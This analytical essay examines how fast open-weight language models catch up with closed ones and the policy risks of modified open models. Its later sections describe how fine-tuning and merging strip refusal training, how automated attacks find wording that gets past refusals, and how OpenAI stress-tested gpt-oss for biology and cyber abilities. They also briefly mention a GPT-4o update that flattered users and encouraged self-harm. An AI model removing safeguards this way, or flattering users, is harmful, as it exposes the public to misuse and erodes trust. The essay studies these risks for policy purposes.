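Cloutier and colleagues, who write for the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, make the best-documented case that the gap is closing. Because each benchmark is useful for only a few years, they divide the history of language models into three periods and use different tests for each. Each period begins when a closed developer releases a model with a new kind of ability, and they measure how long open models take to match that model.

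| Period | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Well over a year |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

They conclude that the catch-up time halves with every period. The decline is convincing, but the claim that it halves depends on treating Claude Opus 4.5 as the model that opened the third period. GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests, and matching it took 6 months, only 29% less than 8.5 months. Three periods are also very few for projecting a trend.

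More importantly, closed developers have been releasing major models more often. Cloutier and colleagues report that the average time between these releases fell from 213 days in the first period to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. At those rates, closed developers would have released about two new models in the 8.5 months open developers took to match one, and about three in the 4.8 months they took later. Each new model may be a smaller step, but by this count open developers were no closer to the current leader when they matched the earlier one.

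So the SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI results are compatible. New kinds of ability reach open models sooner than they used to, while the gap to the newest closed model has stayed roughly the same. Lambert (2026) reached a similar view in February in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. He estimated that the lag was steady at about six months and thought it would most likely continue, at six to nine months. He was surprised that open models had stayed so close, given how much more the top American companies can spend.

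### Who makes the leading open models?

The best open-weight models of late 2026 come from companies that pre-train their own models. The scores below are from version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index and are approximate, because Lambert gave them in conversation.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | About 3 trillion | Low 40s |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | About 1 trillion | 38 |
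| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | About 750 billion | Low 30s |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab, United States | – | Near GLM-5.3 |

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. By Lambert's count it was six months behind the frontier, whereas American open models had usually been eight or nine months behind. The most widely used open models come from companies too. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can rent hundreds of models, were all open-weight models from Chinese companies: Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. (Most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter, as Epoch AI points out, so this isn't a ranking of the whole market.)

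None of these models was built by a dispersed community through merging and fine-tuning. GLM-5.3 comes closest, because Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and improved it only through post-training. On several coding tests it overtook Kimi K3, a model about three times its size. That supports Sernau's belief that models can improve a great deal without a new base model. But Z.ai built on its own weights and attributed the gain to a larger and more varied set of practice tasks and more compute, which hobbyists lack. The best derivatives by outsiders, INTELLECT-3 and Cursor's Composer models, also came from companies with many processors.

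Even so, open developers have far fewer resources than the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and that GPT-5 took 11 times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. If a high-end Nvidia processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, Kimi K2.5 needed about 4 million processor-hours, or $12 million at $3 an hour.

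Developers use most of their compute for research and development. *How open model ecosystems compound* (Lambert, 2026) cites two studies that put this share at about 80%, with the final model taking the other 20%. On that basis, the compute for a model like Kimi K2.5 would cost about $60 million, before wages and data.

Money isn't enough either. xAI's Grok 4 may have used 86 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher on ECI when it came out six months later. Dylan Patel, whose firm SemiAnalysis published Sernau's memo, argues that talent is the scarce resource. In a conversation that Lambert quotes, Patel says that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have regularly fallen behind Chinese developers despite spending more. He considers Moonshot about as skilled as the American leaders but short of compute.

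### Who can copy whom?

Closed developers can read the many methods that open developers publish, but they don't share their own in the same way, so openness may help the leaders as much as the followers. Epoch AI points out that if both sides benefit equally from a new technique, a tenfold advantage in compute remains tenfold.

The open side could even lose ground while finding the larger improvements. Suppose that in one year open researchers publish ideas that double what a given amount of compute can achieve. A closed developer adopts them and also finds private ideas worth another 50%. The open side is then twice as efficient as before, and the closed developer is three times as efficient (2 × 1.5).

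This assumes that the published ideas are new to the closed developer. Lambert thinks they often aren't, because closed laboratories are some months ahead and have already tried many of the same ideas. If the closed developer in the example already knew everything the open researchers published, it would gain only 50% that year and the open side would be catching up. Whether the open side is catching up therefore depends heavily on how much the two sets of ideas overlap, which outsiders can't measure.

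Closed methods also leak when researchers change employers or talk to friends, and rivals learn where to look once they hear that something works. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. Several laboratories also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, though distillation may have helped some of them. As with distillation, developers who copy a method still need time to train their own models.

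Supporters of open development reasonably reply that open laboratories can divide up the experiments. Lambert describes Chinese developers as doing roughly this, by publishing technical reports thorough enough that their peers don't have to repeat the same mistakes. This is one of the few plausible ways for progress to compound, since each published result makes the next model cheaper to develop.

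As a rough illustration, suppose five open laboratories have 100 units of compute each and a closed rival has 1,000. All of them spend 80% on research and the rest on a final training run. If the open laboratories share everything and never repeat each other's experiments, each can draw on 400 units of research, compared with the rival's 800. This would reduce a tenfold disadvantage in research to a twofold one, but each open laboratory would still have only 20 units for its final training run, compared with the rival's 200.

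In practice, sharing is much less complete. Lambert writes that companies often take an open tool, improve it privately and let the public version fall behind. As of May 2026, he knew of no truly open recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most large open models have this design. He also notes that open models still lack the user contributions that Raffel admired in open-source software, so a model's developer bears almost the whole cost of improving it.

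Small developers also have more reason to try risky new methods, because a failed small training run costs far less than a failed run many times larger. DeepSeek, for example, developed GRPO, a cheaper method of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that small developers innovate faster overall. OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and some of these innovations save more compute as models get larger.

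Specialised work may suit open models best. Axios notes that most corporate AI work doesn't need the smartest model. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert says companies want small, fast models that do one repetitive task well, and suggests running a single open-weight model with a separate adapter for each skill. This avoids the problem of combining adapters, because each one works alone. Use of open models is growing. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume that OpenAI's paid developer service had handled in late March.

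### Could the community train its own base model?

The open ecosystem's progress depends on companies continuing to give away expensive models, and several have changed their minds. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models, but Meta later moved towards closed releases. Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. Amazon's Ergo comes with a revenue-sharing licence and restrictions on acceptable use. After Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia in November 2026, Lambert predicted that the company would lose much of its funding for open models.

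A community with its own base model wouldn't have this problem. Lambert has proposed a consortium to pay for one, and thinks it may eventually be the only affordable way for open models to compete at the frontier. He explains that no such model exists because each laboratory, to keep up, has to adapt its hardware, data and software to one another and keep changing all three, which is hard to do with a shared base model.

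Volunteers could instead pool their processors over the internet, but their connections may be too slow for ordinary training, in which processors exchange updates after every step, usually within seconds. A model with 72 billion weights takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and sending that over a 100-megabit connection takes more than three hours. Decentralised projects therefore let each site train alone for many steps, then exchange compressed changes and average them. This is similar to the repeated averaging in ColD Fusion, but the decentralised projects start from random weights and keep the sites' weights close together throughout.

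Training across distant machines works at a moderate scale. In 2024 Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. Covenant-72B followed in 2026, with 72 billion weights and about 1.1 trillion training tokens, and its developers called it the largest run of its kind. The first two compute figures below use the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight per token. The others are estimates by Epoch AI, which labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

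| Model | Year | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (decentralised) | 2024 | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (decentralised) | 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Covenant-72B used a little over half as much compute as Meta used for Llama 2 almost three years earlier. It used about a twelfth as much as Kimi K2.5 and less than a hundredth as much as GPT-5. A twelvefold increase doesn't seem out of reach, but it would only match the final training run of Kimi K2.5, a model from January 2026. The community would also need to run experiments, which use most of a developer's compute, and would need people skilled enough to choose them.

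### How the 2023 forecast turned out

Sernau was right that outsiders would be able to adapt a capable model for very little money, that closed developers couldn't keep their methods secret for long, and that free models would become good enough for a lot of ordinary work. Google has followed some of his advice by publishing the weights of its Gemma models.

His account of how open models would win has held up badly. He expected small models, improved every few days by many people, to outpace large ones that their owners seldom updated. Instead, the leading open models became very large: Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 46 times as many weights as the largest LLaMA. The closed companies also sped up, and now release major models about every seven weeks.

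Open models have not overtaken those of OpenAI and its closed rivals either. Epoch AI finds that every model to reach the ECI frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models, which include most of the best recent open ones, trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Even a lead of a few months has been worth a lot of money. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the memo's claim that the big laboratories "have no moat".

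Lambert still thinks open models could take the lead through a fundamental innovation, such as a way to merge and share expert models or a hundredfold fall in the cost of training. He regards predictions of either as closer to science fiction than to science.

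## What follows for the risk from many modified open models?

Modifying open models can create dangers that the closed leaders haven't created already, even though open models trail them by some months. A closed developer can monitor how people use its model and can withdraw it, but nobody can do either once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights.

The worry about modified models has four premises:

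1. Many people can modify capable models.
2. They can combine each other's work cheaply.
3. Some of the resulting models have dangerous abilities that tests before release missed.
4. This happens faster than defenders and regulators can respond.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that developers can't assume a model will stay as safe as it was in testing, because outsiders can remove its safeguards and fine-tune it for new abilities. Users can also ignore any fix the developer later publishes, and those with bad intentions will.

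*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

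Many people can modify these models, though some changes are much easier than others. Seger and colleagues point out that removing a safeguard takes less effort than adding a dangerous ability, which requires suitable data, computing power and expertise. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. Most users don't need the skill to do this themselves. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, warns that one professional team can publish an unsafe version for everyone else to download.

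Combining modifications also takes little compute, but merging unrelated fine-tunes has gained little so far, and public adapters have helped barely more than random numbers on new tasks. It is much less certain that modification produces dangerous abilities that testing missed. The most direct evidence on this comes from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open models usually report how often the released version refuses harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead studied what a determined attacker could turn gpt-oss into. Before the release, they trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed the attacker had skilled staff, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

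They compared these copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The company had judged o3 to be below "High", its level for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, they also compared the copies with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Field | Effect of the extra training | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
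| Biology | Large gains on many tests | One point better on one internal test, worse on the others; similar on outside tests | Usually the best, by a small margin |
| Cybersecurity | Slight gain, within the margin of error | No better on any test | Not compared |

The biology results show why testing only the released version is not enough. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored above the approximate level of human experts. But Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its use of the web, so the released model probably already had much of the ability. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

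In cybersecurity, the released model had not refused anything in the tests, so the extra training had less to uncover. None of the models, including o3, could complete an exercise in a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the modified models did not reach "High" in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

This is fairly good evidence about gpt-oss in August 2025, because OpenAI's training methods were probably better than those of most outsiders. But it is weakened by OpenAI's wish to release the model, and by the limited training data and simple agent programs that its researchers acknowledge using. They also didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, which probably makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over them than it was.

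The result is also weak evidence about newer models. By July 2026, an open model matched the best closed models from November 2025 on long exercises in simulated networks. Each stronger model needs its own test, but Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such fine-tuning tests before release.

### Does merging weaken safety training?

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A merge changes the same weights that safety training adjusted, so it could undo some of this training even if nobody intended that.

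In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merged models from three safety-trained base models. They merged each base model with either a harmless maths fine-tune or an "uncensored" one that no longer refuses requests, using four methods at five strengths. The table shows how often the merged models complied with 400 harmful requests. For Mistral, the range covers both kinds of merge.

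| Base model | Before merging (%) | With the maths fine-tune (%) | With the uncensored fine-tune (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20 | As low as 9 | Up to 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | As low as 7 | Up to 54 |
| Mistral 7B | 48 | 51–65 | 51–65 |

The safety of the merged models depended on which fine-tune went into the merge and how well the base model already resisted harmful requests. The merging method made little difference. The maths fine-tune didn't really make Qwen and Llama safer, since Ma and colleagues trace most of the improvement in their safety scores to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. It did no obvious damage to those two models, but even benign maths training made Mistral less safe.

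Asking each question only once can also be misleading. On a sample of 50 requests, the Qwen maths merges complied 10% to 24% of the time when asked directly, and 28% to 38% when an automated attack searched for wording that would get past their refusals. The Llama maths merges stayed at 12% or below. Qwen complied 48% of the time under the same attack before merging, so its merges had inherited the weakness.

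Merging two safe models can also weaken one of their protections. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes merging a small Google model trained to refuse harmful requests with another trained to recognise them. The merged model still refused requests, but largely lost the ability to tell which were harmful. Refusal training had changed each layer's weights four to five times as much as recognition training, so the refusal changes dominated the merge.

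A model that refuses less often doesn't necessarily know anything more dangerous. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports on merging two instruction-trained models, each with its own pretrained version. The merged models did worse on a test of toxic language, but their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. Such a merge could still be more useful to an attacker than the pretrained model, because it could keep the instruction-trained model's skill at carrying out tasks while losing its refusals. The paper's claim that a merge must be at least as safe as the pretrained model, which is already public, therefore goes too far.

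Song and Zheng warn that combining individually harmless models may create unexpected vulnerabilities. This is plausible because Sakana's merge of Japanese and maths models solved problems that none of its parents could. None of these experiments produced a seriously dangerous model from harmless parents, but they weren't designed to look for one. Casper and colleagues list merging among the attacks that researchers haven't yet tested on models built to resist tampering.

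### Why the harm doesn't depend on compounding

Wide access can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a certain model to attempt mass harm. If the developer gives access to 1,000 people chosen at random, the chance that the group includes such a person is 1%. If the developer gives the same model to 100,000 people chosen at random, the chance is 63%.

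Some of the harm is already happening. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse material involving children. This did not require the best available model or improvements that build on one another. Once a harmful version exists, people can copy it indefinitely.

The largest language models are harder to misuse because they are expensive to run. At four bits per weight, a model with 3 trillion weights takes up 1.5 terabytes, which requires at least nineteen 80-gigabyte processors. Tse and colleagues therefore think the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. This protection will weaken over time because hardware gets cheaper and distillation can transfer some of these models' abilities to smaller ones.

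Accidents can spread too. If many products use the same few base models, one flaw can affect all of them, and each product's owner has to install the fix. Fine-tuning can add flaws, because even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations may reuse a public fine-tune without repeating the original safety training. Tse and colleagues leave out the risk of losing control of an AI system, because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights increases it.

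Whether defenders can keep up with modified models depends on the kind of harm. A software company may be able to fix a flaw within days, though its customers still have to install the update. A new vaccine takes much longer. If attackers need a month to adapt a model and defenders need two years to prepare, attackers can be ready long before defenders are, even if the model never improves again.

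### Testing for what a model could become

A developer who releases weights has to allow for everything people may do with them later. The release leaves a margin of safety only if

C + M + L < D

where C is the model's tested ability in a dangerous field, M is what modification can add today, L is what later methods will add while people still use the model, and D is the level at which it becomes dangerous.

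Suppose D is 100, C is 80 and M is 8. The modified model is then 12 points below the danger level. If better methods add 5 points a year, it will reach that level in about two and a half years. A closed developer can test again next year and withdraw the model if necessary, but an open developer has to leave enough margin before release.

OpenAI's experiment estimated C and M together. Nobody can measure L in advance because it depends on methods that don't exist yet, though past improvements give some idea of its size. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a finished model, such as giving it tools or better prompts. They estimated that most of these helped as much as multiplying training compute by more than five. AI agents are getting better at fine-tuning, which could make L larger.

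Tse and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They recommend that developers consider the whole range of likely variants and set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any major change to the training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release. Retesting old open models when community methods improve would also make sense. Although nobody can recall the weights by then, defenders would know what to prepare for.

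One test of one variant isn't enough, either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models. Models trained on the same data with the same settings could still get substantially different safety scores because their random starting conditions differed.

Developers can lower the risk before release by removing dangerous material from the pre-training data, which leaves less for later training to bring out. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this made models much more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. In one, filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. OpenAI had less success when it roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, as the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

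Releasing a model in stages gives testers more time. Z.ai first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered wider access through its own servers, and finally published the weights. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example, though three of them work at Z.ai. A staged release lets a developer stop before publishing the weights, which can't be undone, but it can't reveal every use that people will later find for the model.

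### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document the model and summarise its training data, among other duties. Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The main criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model.

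Freshfields explains that if the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. The new provider's duties normally cover only the modification, but with a systemic-risk model the new provider has to meet all the systemic-risk obligations and notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

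The rule would apply to some large projects, such as Composer 2, if Cursor is right that its further training used about three times as much compute as the base model. The attacker OpenAI imagined could stay well below the limit. At $3 per processor-hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a million dollars buys about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a seventh of the fallback limit for systemic-risk models.

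A series of small changes is even harder to catch. Suppose ten people in turn each add training worth 5% of the original compute. Together they add 50%, but none of them comes close to the one-third threshold. A merge uses almost no training compute, so it would stay under the threshold whatever the merged model can do. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

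Compute is only a rule of thumb, though. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the underlying test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could therefore act on a change that used little compute but had a large effect. In a chain of ten changes, it may be hard to say whose change was significant. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as part of the same model.

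A high limit spares thousands of hobbyists from paperwork over harmless fine-tunes, and a criminal would ignore the paperwork anyway. But the limit is based on the effort that went into a change, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is.

### The case against early restrictions

Supporters of open weights argue for judging a release only by how much it adds to the risk that already exists. By this standard gpt-oss added little, because another open model already did about as well on most biology tests. This standard is sensible for a single release, but it can miss how small increases add up over many. If each release raises the best open model's dangerous ability by 3 points and everyone considers 3 points negligible, ten releases will raise it by 30. Wallace and colleagues also warn of this and recommend looking at the absolute level of risk as well.

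Open weights also help people make AI safer. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Some research on a model's internal workings is impossible without its weights. Security teams can run an open model on their own computers and adapt it to their systems without sending private data to another company.

These arguments became more urgent in July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the early signatories, and that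 Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed.

The signatories accept that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that more outside testers will find more flaws. They add that relying on a few closed models is risky too, since those can fail or be breached.

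Anthropic didn't sign. In a post explaining why, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and considers those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

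Amodei also doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology. He fears a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

Critics suspect commercial motives. The investor Bill Gurley said that open weights compete with Anthropic's business strategy, The Next Web reports. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* observes that Anthropic's preferred policies favour companies that already have the computing power. It also notes that signatories have their own interests. Nvidia, for example, sells more widely if there are many small developers instead of a few large ones. These motives are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't show whether the claims are true.

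The letter and Amodei both support rigorous testing, but they differ over what to do while the evidence is incomplete. The letter favours protections against "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable for most software because the developer can usually fix the problem later. It is a much weaker policy for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the weights will already be public by the time anyone has demonstrated the harm.
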